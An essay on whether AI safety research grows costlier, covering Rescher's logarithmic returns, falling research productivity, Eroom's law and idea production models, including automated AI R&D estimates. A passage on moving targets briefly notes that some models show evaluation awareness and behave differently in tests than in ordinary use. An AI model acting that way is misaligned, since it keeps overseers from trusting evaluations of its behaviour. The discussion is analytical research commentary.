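# Does AI safety research grow costlier as alignment problems get harder?

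## The cost-escalation principle and what it would mean for AI safety

Cost escalation is a pattern in which each new research finding costs more than the last one of the same importance. Philosophers and economists have described it in physics, medicine and the making of computer chips. Whether it also holds for AI safety research, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, is an open question. The question matters because AI systems are improving quickly. Safety budgets can grow too, but if the cost of each new safety finding rises exponentially, more money alone will not let the field keep up.

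*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides technical AI safety research into four areas. It describes the aim of this research as making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe the harms from a system are. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures that the other measures don't prevent. Alignment, which falls mostly under development, means making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. In practice researchers work on behaviour, because nobody yet knows what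 coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

Investment in AI capabilities still outpaces investment in safety, and Casper and Mindermann want public and private funders to spend faster so that safety research can keep up. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs a separate international report on AI safety, points to the same gap between the technology and its safeguards in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More spending closes this gap only if the cost of each finding stays roughly the same. *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge* describes this problem in biomedical research, where even a greatly increased investment fails to produce a matching increase in output when the unit cost of production is rising.

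### Rescher's law

The best-known strong version of the principle comes from *Scientific Progress* (1978) by Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. Rescher started from the physicist Max Planck's remark that every advance in science makes the next task harder, places greater demands on researchers and forces them to divide their labour more finely. He added a rate for this increase in difficulty, which Planck had not given, and called it the law of logarithmic returns.

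Rescher's derivation in *Epistemology* (2003) begins by separating information from knowledge. Information is everything in the journals and databases, and knowledge is only the important part of it. Rescher measures a new item's importance by how much it adds relative to the existing stock. A thousand new pages matter a good deal to a field that has ten thousand, and hardly at all to a field that has ten million. If I is the stock of information and ΔI the addition, significance is the ratio ΔI/I. Summing those ratios as the stock grows gives a logarithm, so knowledge K equals log I. He also assumes that information accumulates roughly in proportion to the resources people spend gathering it, so knowledge grows as the logarithm of the total resources spent.

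If the number of major findings equals the base-10 logarithm of total effort, then 10 units of effort yield one finding, 100 yield two and 1,000 yield three. Each further finding requires total effort to grow tenfold, so the second takes 90 more units and the third takes 900 more. A field that puts in a constant 10 units a year makes its first finding after one year, its second after ten, its third after a hundred and its fourth after a thousand. To keep findings coming at a steady rate, effort has to grow exponentially. If findings have to come at an increasing rate, because each generation of AI brings new hazards sooner than the last, then even exponential growth in effort falls behind.

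The derivation is weaker than its arithmetic suggests. The logarithm follows directly from the choice to define significance as a share of the existing stock, rather than from an observation. That definition is open to question, because one short paper can overturn a large literature. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher (2006) himself calls the measurement of knowledge "a vexed and complicated enterprise" and offers his figures as rough. The law therefore needs other support, either from the historical record, which bibliometric studies have since checked, or from a mechanism that would make costs rise in this way.

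### Why the next finding costs more

Rescher (1996) proposes a mechanism for cost escalation in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*. He compares science to exploring a territory made up of physical conditions such as temperature, pressure, field strength and particle velocity. People begin at what he calls home base, the ordinary conditions in which their senses evolved, where observation costs almost nothing. Once they have found what their unaided senses can detect, they need instruments to explore further.

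Instruments come in levels, each roughly an order of magnitude better than the last in precision, sensitivity, energy or some similar respect. Each new level reveals new phenomena, which theorists then explain. Eventually the level reaches discovery saturation, when it has yielded its major findings and further work with the same equipment produces nothing of comparable importance. Rescher borrows an analogy from the astronomer Arthur Eddington: a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh will never catch smaller fish, however long he trawls. He needs a finer net, and in science the finer instruments cost more because they have to reach conditions further from ordinary ones. Near a physical limit such as absolute zero or the speed of light, each further step towards the limit is exponentially harder than the last.

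Rescher thinks the limit on scientific discovery is economic. Nature will not run out of things to discover, but finding them costs money. He calls research an arms race against nature, in which a researcher gains nothing by repeating last year's experiment well, because only doing it first counts.

This is a plausible explanation of why costs rise, but it is weaker evidence that they rise exponentially. Exponential growth requires each level to cost a fixed multiple of the level below. A tenfold gain in performance doesn't show this, because an instrument ten times as sensitive might cost twice as much or a hundred times as much. Testing the claim requires data on actual spending.

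### What "costlier" can mean

People who say that research is getting harder tend to combine several claims. The most modest is that marginal cost, the cost of the next finding given those already made, rises. In his remark, Planck claimed only this. A much stronger claim is that marginal cost rises exponentially. Suppose the first finding costs one unit and each later one costs one unit more than the one before. The twentieth then costs 20 units, which a field with a moderately growing budget can afford. (This is a case of power-law cost, where the total cost grows as a fixed power of the number of findings, here roughly the square.) If each finding instead costs twice as much as the one before, the twentieth costs 524,288 units. The two series are similar over the first two or three findings, so a short record of rising costs is poor evidence for exponential growth.

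Under the cost-escalation principle, later discoveries are also as important as earlier ones, even though they cost more. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought they were both more expensive and less important. In a passage that Rescher (2012) quotes in *The problem of future knowledge*, Peirce recalls the early chemist Wollaston making great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, and complains that a thousand chemists with elaborate apparatus can no longer match them. Rescher replies that major advances replace the old framework rather than make it more precise, and that a very small effect can bring one about, as a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit did for general relativity.

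Rescher has good reason to insist that later findings are as important as earlier ones. If they were trivial, society could stop paying for them, and cost escalation would hardly matter. But constant importance is also the hardest claim to check. Rescher's 2003 book includes Nobel Prizes and academy memberships among its yardsticks. Committees award a roughly fixed number of these each year, so counting them would show steady progress regardless of how much scientists actually made.

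In safety research too, whether costs rise can depend on how progress is measured. Rescher compares research to pumping air out of a chamber, where removing the first 90 per cent of the air takes about as much work as removing the next 9 per cent, or the 0.9 per cent after that. Suppose one safety method cuts a model's failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a later method, at the same cost, cuts it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If progress is measured by the ratio of the reduction, the two methods are equally important and the cost of progress has not changed. If it is measured by the number of failures prevented, the first method prevents nine per hundred uses and the second prevents 0.9, so the cost per failure prevented has risen tenfold. Both measures are valid. The number of failures prevented seems the better guide for a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice, but for a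 system that could help to build a weapon, eliminating the last fraction of a per cent may be what matters.

The cost of research can be measured in researcher hours, in money and computing, or in calendar time, and these need not change together. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that the density of computer chips still doubles every two years, but that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI safety could follow a different pattern. An AI agent that designs and runs experiments replaces researcher hours with computing, so a finding might require less human work but more electricity. Anyone who claims that safety research is getting cheaper therefore has to say which of these costs is falling.

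Calendar time matters in its own right because AI developers work to release dates. Finding a flaw after a model's public release is less useful than finding it a month earlier, and Casper and Mindermann list rapid auditing under time pressure as one of the areas that need research. Spending more saves time only up to a point. Teams can run independent experiments in parallel, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it.

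A slowdown is still not inevitable. The essayist Gwern observes that problems may get exponentially harder while the resources going into them also grow exponentially, in which case the outcome depends on which grows faster.

### A price drop is not a reversal

New tools make some findings abruptly cheaper, but Rescher's account leads us to expect this, so such a fall in cost doesn't refute it. He quotes Peirce's remark that science "advances by leaps", each set off by a new means of observation or a new way of reasoning about observations. A new instrument opens unexplored ground, and researchers make the easy discoveries first, which produces a burst of cheap findings before the new level saturates as the old one did.

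The logarithmic law gives the size of the burst. If a tool makes all research a hundred times cheaper, the same spending buys a hundred times the effort, which yields two extra findings because the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2. A millionfold price cut yields six. After these extra findings, each new one still costs ten times as much as the last, because the price cut lowers the cost curve without changing its slope.

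A reversal is a sustained fall in the cost of successive findings of the same importance. Showing one requires the costs of several successive findings made since the tool arrived, all of comparable importance and measured in the same unit, with later findings costing less than earlier ones. Comparing a single result from before the tool arrived with a single result from after is not enough.

In an intermediate case, powerful new tools would keep arriving, each before the last had saturated. Each burst would still follow Rescher's pattern, but the price of a finding could keep falling as long as new tools kept coming, which would count as a reversal for anyone paying for the research. Under the base-10 law, the tools would have to make research ten times cheaper per finding just to keep the price level, which is a steep requirement but not an absurd one in computing.

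Falling equipment prices don't mean that new discoveries are getting cheaper. Rescher gives the example of the emanation electroscope, a device for measuring how quickly a gas such as thorium loses its radioactivity. At the start of the twentieth century, only research laboratories had one. It reached graduate students in the mid-1930s and college courses by 1949, and eventually a cheap commercial model began to appear in high schools. By then the research laboratories had moved theirs to the attic, and the instrument no longer led to new physics. Similarly, a fall in the cost of repeating last year's safety experiment is weak evidence of what next year's finding will cost.

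### A moving target

Rescher takes nature to be uniform. In his 2012 paper, he gives the speed of sound and the specific gravity of lead as examples of facts that will still hold, at least approximately, for future scientists. But the problem AI safety researchers study changes while they work on it, because each new model is more capable than the one before. Casper and Mindermann describe a field in which people regularly introduce benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do or tends to do), improve on them, game them and exhaust them. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in the two.

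This could raise costs more than Rescher supposed. If a safeguard that worked on one model fails on its successor, researchers have to pay again to solve a problem they had already solved, and costs rise even without discovery saturation. But changing models can also weaken the mechanism he describes, because each one may bring new phenomena that simple tools can detect, so researchers never need much more powerful tools. Developers also build what they study, so unlike physicists studying the electron, they can try to make it easier to measure. For example, an AI company can try to train a model whose written reasoning stays honest and readable, which Casper and Mindermann make a research priority.

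They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, people lacked incentives to use what they already knew, and the cost of new findings had little to do with the incidents.

Returns could still be logarithmic even if the exploration analogy fails. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts the same curve for any area made up of many disparate, one-off problems, including lobbying and industrial innovation. The argument requires only a supply of dissimilar problems, which a succession of new AI models may well provide. It does not depend on a fixed nature or a physical frontier.

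## The record in older sciences

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, ran the most direct test of Rescher's law, using nineteenth-century data on mathematics and physics. Manpower was the investment, and the number of first-rate contributors was the return. As the law predicts, the number of first-rate contributors grew only as the logarithm of manpower, except in the early phase of each discipline, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Also as predicted, this number grew more slowly when the standard for counting someone as first-rate was higher.

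Costs rose along the same curve in mathematics and physics, which Rescher's own explanation doesn't easily account for. He attributed rising costs to the need for ever more powerful instruments, but a nineteenth-century mathematician needed little more than paper. Either mathematics has another source of rising costs that happens to produce the same curve, or instruments were never the main cause in physics. In both cases, a field with cheap equipment is still subject to the law.

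The law is also a poor guide to any particular decade. The ratio of returns to investment fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science moves in cycles, so a few years of rising returns may only be the good part of a cycle. The choice of how to measure output mattered even more. Nineteenth-century mathematics showed constant or increasing returns when output was counted in formulas, theorems and axioms. Wagner-Döbler calls this scientific "mass production", in which ordinary results took no more investment than before while first-rate contributions became harder to achieve.

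### The early-phase exception

Under a square-root law, a field of 100 people has 10 first-rate contributors and a field of 10,000 has 100. Under a base-10 logarithmic law, the numbers are 2 and 4. If findings also follow the square-root law, n findings take n² units of effort, so the tenth takes 19 units and the hundredth takes 199. Total effort therefore follows a power law. To make one finding a year, the field needs 1 unit of effort in the first year, 3 in the second and 5 in the third, so its yearly effort rises linearly rather than exponentially.

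AI safety is young enough that the exception may apply. Steady budget growth would then keep producing findings for now, and budgets would need to grow exponentially only later. Nobody can say how much later, because it isn't clear whether a field's early phase ends after a certain number of years, researchers or findings. A field that recruits very quickly, or hands its experiments to AI agents, might get through its early phase in a few years.

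Some of the gentle early slope in the square-root pattern may also come from the way reputations form. When a discipline has only thirty members, historians remember a large share of them simply because they were there at the start. A field heading for logarithmic returns could look much the same in its early years, so a run of easy early safety findings would be poor evidence about the next twenty years.

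### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) moved the question from people to technologies. Their method rests on one equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in something measurable, such as the density of computer chips. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, or the number of scientists a field could employ if it spent all the money on wages. If growth holds steady while the effective number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen.

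Research productivity fell in every area studied. The yearly rates below come from a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Field and period | Input | Output | Yearly fall in research productivity | Effort must double about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Chip research spending | Chip density | 6.8% | 10 years |
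| Four major US crops, since 1960 | Crop research | Yield | 4–6% | 12–17 years |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Drug companies' research spending | Approvals by the US regulator | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Clinical trials | Lower mortality | 7.2% | 10 years |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | Lower mortality | 5.2% | 13 years |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | All research and development (R&D) | Total factor productivity | 5.3% | 13 years |

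Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The last row means that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

In some fields, costs rise much more with each doubling than in others, which these yearly rates don't show. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the cost of a doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling cost only about 14 per cent more than the one before. Crop yields grew by about 80 per cent between 1969 and 2009, less than one doubling, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold over those years, depending on the crop. Both records fit an exponential. But chip makers could pay their rising costs out of a growing market, and a field whose costs rose as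 steeply per doubling as those of crop research would struggle to do the same.

Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress reviewed the evidence for the OECD in an essay also called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found few exceptions to the pattern. Studies of firms in China and Germany agree with the American results. Direct measures of science are less consistent. The number of papers per author was very stable through the twentieth century and has since risen slightly, much as Wagner-Döbler's theorem counts would suggest. The share of Nobel Prizes that went to work from the preceding 20 years fell from nearly 90 per cent before the 1970s to about half. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two prize-winning discoveries, the answers showed no clear preference for recent work over work from the 1940s. That is roughly what we would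 expect if discoveries stayed equally important while costing more to make, although a prize committee's habits could also produce this result.

### Eroom's law

Drug development is the best-known case of cost escalation. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore, whose law describes the regular doubling of chip density. Over the same period, chemists gained robots that screen huge libraries of compounds, computational drug design, and modern biotechnology. Each made some step of the work far cheaper, but the total cost of developing a drug kept rising.

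A doubling every nine years is a rise of about 8 per cent a year, more than twice the 3.5 per cent that Bloom and colleagues found for drugs. Part of the gap probably arises because Eroom's law uses spending adjusted for general inflation, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide spending by scientists' wages. Wages tend to rise faster than prices, so the resources needed for research appear to grow faster when measured in dollars than when measured in people.

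Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes. One is what they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on drugs that already work well, so its added benefit is small and detecting it takes a large trial. Halving the size of an effect requires about four times as many patients. Regulators also raised their standards after disasters such as thalidomide. Companies tended to overspend on projects, and they relied too much on brute-force screening, which finds molecules that bind tightly to a target but often fail in patients.

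The usual explanation, that chemists had already found the easy drugs, ranked lower because decades' worth of unexploited targets remained. If that diagnosis is right, much of Eroom's law has little to do with a shortage of easy discoveries. The higher-ranked causes could still apply to AI safety. Each new safeguard has to improve on those already in place, people may demand more proof as the stakes rise, and an automatic test can select for methods that pass it but fail in use.

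### Easy findings, long training and crowded fields

Three explanations recur across these fields, and they lead to different predictions. The simplest is that people make the easy discoveries first. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* compares the discovery of phosphorus in the 1670s, by a man examining his own urine, with that of element 117. Discovering element 117 required a rare isotope from Tennessee, a reactor and an accelerator in two Russian cities, and a global team of theorists, who inferred that the element had existed for a few milliseconds. On this account, the cost of the next discovery depends on how many discoveries people have already made.

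The economist Benjamin Jones argues that growing knowledge places a "burden of knowledge" on newcomers, who have to learn what earlier researchers found before adding to it, which takes longer every generation. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) describes this as an influential structural explanation. Jones found that inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. Jan Brendel and Sascha Schweitzer found a similar rise in the age at which mathematicians first publish in leading journals. The burden should be lighter in a young field. AI safety researchers do have to learn machine learning first, but an AI system already trained on the literature might reduce that burden.

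Crowding also raises the cost of a finding, but strictly speaking it isn't cost escalation, because it depends on how many people are working now and the cost would come back down if the field shrank. If the few most talented people are already in a field, extra recruits add less than those who came before them, and they may duplicate one another's work. As Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, the economists Ekerdt and Wu showed that average productivity falls while research draws in people less suited to it, and that this fall is temporary. In the historical data, the number of researchers and the stock of findings rise together almost every year, which makes crowding and cost escalation very hard to tell apart.

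If crowding is the main problem, a safety funder can get more findings from the same money by spreading it over more years or more separate problems, but this doesn't help if the easy findings have already been made.

### Percentages and absolute amounts

Most of the dispute over Bloom and colleagues concerns their baseline, which counts a constant percentage improvement as constant progress. Clancy uses American corn to illustrate the alternative, which is to count absolute gains. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields were growing, the same 1.5 bushels was a 1.5 per cent improvement at the start and a 1 per cent improvement at the end. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity, although a farmer who sells corn by the bushel might not.

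Research productivity in chips has fallen if progress is measured in percentage growth, but it has soared if progress is measured in transistors added per researcher. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal, and argues that nobody should be surprised if going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million takes more people than the first doubling did. Webb's reply, reported by Slate Star Codex, is that percentages are the natural unit of discovery, because a new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller in one dimension fits 5 per cent more on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This argument is persuasive for chips but less so for corn, and for many safety problems nobody has yet made the argument either way.

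Slate Star Codex goes further and says that we should expect steady progress from exponentially growing inputs unless evidence shows otherwise. Psychology began with perhaps ten people, who produced perhaps ten insights worth a page in a textbook. The field now has about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, and nobody expects them to produce a hundred thousand such insights per generation. Likewise, if economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 per cent a year.

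This criticism is that the data are correct but no cause for alarm, so it supports the view that safety research will get costlier. It doesn't show that returns are logarithmic, though. The psychology example rules out returns proportional to manpower, but a square-root law would predict about a thousand insights from today's psychologists, which isn't obviously absurd.

### Doubts about the measurements

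Alexey Guzey's objection is more damaging because he doubts that anyone has measured research productivity at all. According to Shkliarevsky, Guzey argues that total factor productivity is a bad measure of innovation and that a handful of industries can't represent all research, and he concludes, "We don't really know." Clancy agrees that the measure is bad, because total factor productivity can slow when consumers spend more on services or workers move house less often, and neither has much to do with discovery.

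Guzey and Rischel also point out that progress often comes from new kinds of technology. For example, people built cars after breeding faster horses got harder. Bloom and colleagues have a partial answer in their medical data, which count lives saved by any kind of technology, whether antibiotics, chemotherapy or gene therapy. Each year of life saved still took more research over time. They also looked at firms' sales, employment and market value, which can grow through any kind of technology, and found that raising these by a given percentage took more and more research. But those figures depend on much besides research. A firm that enters a larger market, for instance, can earn more with the same technology.

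Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide this year's productivity growth by this year's researchers, although research raises productivity over many years and the resulting knowledge depreciates. A fixed delay alone can't produce the measured decline in research productivity. If effort doubles every 13 years and results take 13 years to arrive, the method understates research productivity by half in every year, and the trend stays the same. Depreciation is a better reason to doubt the decline, because part of each year's research only replaces knowledge that has lost its value, so measured growth understates what researchers achieved.

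### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

The newest challenges use data on individual firms. Fort and colleagues linked data on all private-sector employers in the United States from 1977 onwards to patents, which they treat as a more direct sign of new ideas than economic growth. Earlier economists had found that patents per researcher fell. Fort and colleagues find a similar pattern among publicly listed companies, but they also find that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose across all firms between 1977 and 2017. Asterisk, describing the 2025 version of the study, reports that patents per dollar rose 50 per cent for the average firm and that breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones.

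Fort and colleagues also estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1 per cent change in a firm's research spending. It rose from 0.26 to 0.48 over four decades. An elasticity below one means diminishing returns. At 0.48, patents grow roughly with the square root of spending, so a firm that doubles its spending gets about 39 per cent more patents. But returns diminish less sharply than they used to, which is the opposite of what one would expect if research were getting costlier. The estimates aren't causal, as Fort and colleagues say, and patents cover only some ideas.

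Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, measure output by firms' productivity instead of their patents. They find that the marginal return to research, the extra revenue from one more dollar of accumulated R&D, doubled in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They also ask why managers kept raising their research budgets if research productivity in private firms fell by 8 to 10 per cent a year. That argument is weaker than their data, because a company whose market is growing may pay more for a 1 per cent improvement that is now worth more.

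Ando and colleagues attribute the doubled return to obsolescence. A firm invests in research until the return just covers the cost of capital plus the rate at which its results lose their value. Interest rates and after-tax research costs fell over the period, so a higher return implies that results were losing their value faster. Ando and colleagues think that firms have become better at finding ideas and that each firm's ideas destroy the value of its rivals' ideas. Nokia, for instance, dropped its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones.

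This partly reconciles the two camps. Bloom and colleagues measure lasting growth, Fort and colleagues measure new patents, and Ando and colleagues measure what a firm earns before a rival overtakes it. Ideas could be as easy to find as ever while lasting gains become more expensive. AI safeguards can also become obsolete, since one that works on one model may fail on the next. The number of new safeguards per dollar could therefore stay high while the cost of keeping models safe kept rising.

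The dispute was still open in mid-2026. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, list at least five measures of research productivity and find that they don't rise and fall together. Publications per researcher have risen sharply, while measures of novelty and disruption show no similar gain. Wagner-Döbler found the same split between the number of theorems and the number of first-rate mathematicians. Fort's breakthrough patents are the main evidence against this pattern. They deserve weight because Fort used them to try to count important ideas, and their cost appears to have fallen.

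### Predictions for a new field

The safest forecast from this record is that when a field keeps working on one fixed measure, each further percentage improvement will probably cost more than the last. A safety team that spends years lowering the same failure rate on the same kind of model should expect this. The record does not show how fast the team's costs would rise. Each doubling of chip density cost 14 per cent more than the last, while costs rose much more steeply for crops, and that range is wide enough to fit almost any budget forecast.

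The sample also tends to favor mature fields. Economists chose chips, corn and heart disease because people had recorded a comparable measure of each for decades. A field gets such a measure once people agree on what counts as progress, which tends to happen when the field is no longer young. Wagner-Döbler's data include early phases, and the logarithmic law fitted worst in those years.

Rising costs also do not determine how fast a field advances. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas do get harder to find while people get better at finding them, and that over the long run the improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty. Much of that improvement came from moving to new areas. In Fort and colleagues' data, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, as firms in information and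 professional services took over. An economy can keep its research productive by leaving expensive problems for cheaper ones. Safety researchers have less freedom to do so, because a hazard remains after they stop working on it.

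## Mathematical models of what the next finding costs

Mathematical models help because a short record of rising costs fits several curves. Each model derives its curve from stated assumptions, which we can compare with how safety research works.

### Problems of every size

Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns by treating a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit (the value of a solution). In this model, the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that hard problems are worth as much as easy ones on average, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

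Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first, and each tenfold band of difficulty holds n problems with an average benefit of b. Clearing any band yields n × b, but costs about ten times as much as clearing the band below it. The latest band therefore accounts for most of the spending so far, and every tenfold rise in total resources R buys the same benefit:

total benefit ≈ n × b × log₁₀(R / R₀)

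Here R₀ is the amount of work at which the first band begins to produce results. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of work, and each later one takes 5 per cent more than the one before. Working through them in order solves 49 problems with 200 units of work, 62 with 400, 76 with 800 and 90 with 1,600, so each doubling of work solves about 14 more.

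Researchers rarely know how hard a problem is before they try it, so Cotton-Barratt also considers the extremes of perfect knowledge and no knowledge. With perfect knowledge, researchers would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. That ratio also spans several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic. Better priorities therefore get more from the same resources, but each further gain still takes more resources than the last. With no knowledge, researchers would work on every problem at once, and returns would fall off more slowly. In the 100-problem example, the value of an extra unit of work falls by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the logarithmic law predicts 2, but only because the field is running out of problems and can concentrate on the few that remain. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

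Cotton-Barratt also finds support for the law in data on drug approvals, quality of life and the history of research. In safety, the assumption most likely to fail is that difficulty and benefit are unrelated. Catching a model that behaves well only during tests is probably harder and more valuable than stopping a chatbot from swearing. If a problem that is a hundred times harder is typically worth ten times as much, each tenfold band of difficulty is worth about three times the one below, and total benefit grows as the square root of resources. This is the milder pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in young disciplines. If easier problems are more valuable, returns are worse than logarithmic and total benefit approaches a ceiling.

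Alignment might also turn out to be one large problem. A companion essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, covers this case by considering a task whose difficulty someone can't place even to an order of magnitude. That person should put no more than about 30 per cent probability on any tenfold range. If they spread their belief evenly over five such ranges, each tenfold rise in spending adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Expected returns then grow logarithmically with spending, but actual returns are zero until somebody solves the problem, so the field would have no early findings from which to estimate its costs.

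### The idea production function

Economists usually describe research with an idea production function, an equation for how fast a technology improves. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the chip and crop data, introduced the standard version in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

(dA/dt) / A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is its rate of improvement, so the left side is a growth rate. I is the research input, for example the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures crowding. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done this year. When it is lower, they get less than twice as much done because they duplicate or obstruct one another's work. β (beta) measures growing difficulty. When β is above 0, the same researchers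 produce a smaller percentage improvement as A rises.

If research input grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at r = λ/β times that rate. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. These values make r about 0.31, so research input has to grow by 3.2 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent.

With the same values, suppose a team of constant size takes ten years to bring a technology from almost nothing to a certain level. It will need about 53 years, counted from the start, to reach twice that level, because 2^2.4 is 5.3. Hiring ten times as many people makes the work only 5.6 times faster because of crowding, so it takes 1.8 times as many researcher-years even when the problem itself is no harder.

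Bloom's critics and defenders could agree on every number in the equation and still disagree about which kind of returns it shows, because progress can be measured in percentages or absolute amounts. When λ is 1, the total effort needed to reach level A grows as A^β. If progress is measured by A itself, effort therefore follows a power law. If each doubling of A counts as one finding, every finding multiplies total effort by the same factor, and returns are logarithmic.

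*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that the historical data can't cleanly separate crowding (λ) from growing difficulty (β), so assuming more crowding lowers the estimate of growing difficulty. It also tries a version with no growing difficulty, in which the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the number of researchers. The two versions differ most clearly when a field stops adding researchers, because progress then slows if problems are getting harder but continues at the same rate if crowding is the only effect.

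In research on AI itself, r appears to be much higher. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used published papers as a proxy for research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged the underlying values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

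Improvements still get harder to find at these values. Once AI software is twice as efficient, the same research team makes percentage improvements about half as fast. But if AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research labour, which at λ = 1.40 speeds up the work by a factor of 2.6. Each doubling of efficiency then takes only 76 per cent as long as the one before. A field can therefore accelerate while each step gets harder, provided that its findings enlarge its own workforce. A better safeguard usually doesn't do this directly, as better AI software does, but it may let a company trust its AI systems with more of the work.

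The estimates are fragile. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.2, and the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their annual output. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent gains from software may have come from computing. When Ho and Whitfill assume that computing makes up about two-thirds of research input and that only labour grows, every central estimate of r falls below 1.

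Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing, using data from four leading AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judge these results inconclusive. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on an index of model capabilities raised AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual increase has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is growing.

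Applying the equation to safety research requires a single number for A. The inverse of a failure rate might work, but it covers only one kind of failure. Research input is also hard to count, particularly in a new field, where a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one, as Erdil and colleagues note. If safeguards improved by 30 per cent a year, r would be 0.5 when counting a specialist workforce that grew by 60 per cent a year, but 2 when counting a wider research community that grew by 15 per cent. Even with good data on output, Erdil and colleagues often found no measure of input that fitted significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort made no difference.

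### Generate, check and learn

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a style of research that AI systems already use in mathematics. An AI generates a batch of candidate findings and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The accepted candidates join a store of knowledge, and the AI trains on that store before it generates the next batch. Apart from a constant factor, the total cost R of making D different genuine discoveries is

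R(D) ≈ c × D^α

where c is the cost of generating one candidate. The exponent α (alpha), which is greater than 1, describes how heavily the AI's valid output concentrates on a few findings.

The cost of a new finding rises because the AI keeps generating findings it has already made. In this model, the probability that a valid candidate is the finding at rank j is proportional to 1/j^α, where rank 1 is the finding the AI generates most often. After S valid candidates, the AI has probably come across every finding with a probability of at least about 1 in S, which is roughly the first S^(1/α) findings. So D discoveries take about D^α valid candidates. At α = 1.5, the first 100 discoveries take about 1,000 candidates and the first 1,000 take about 32,000.

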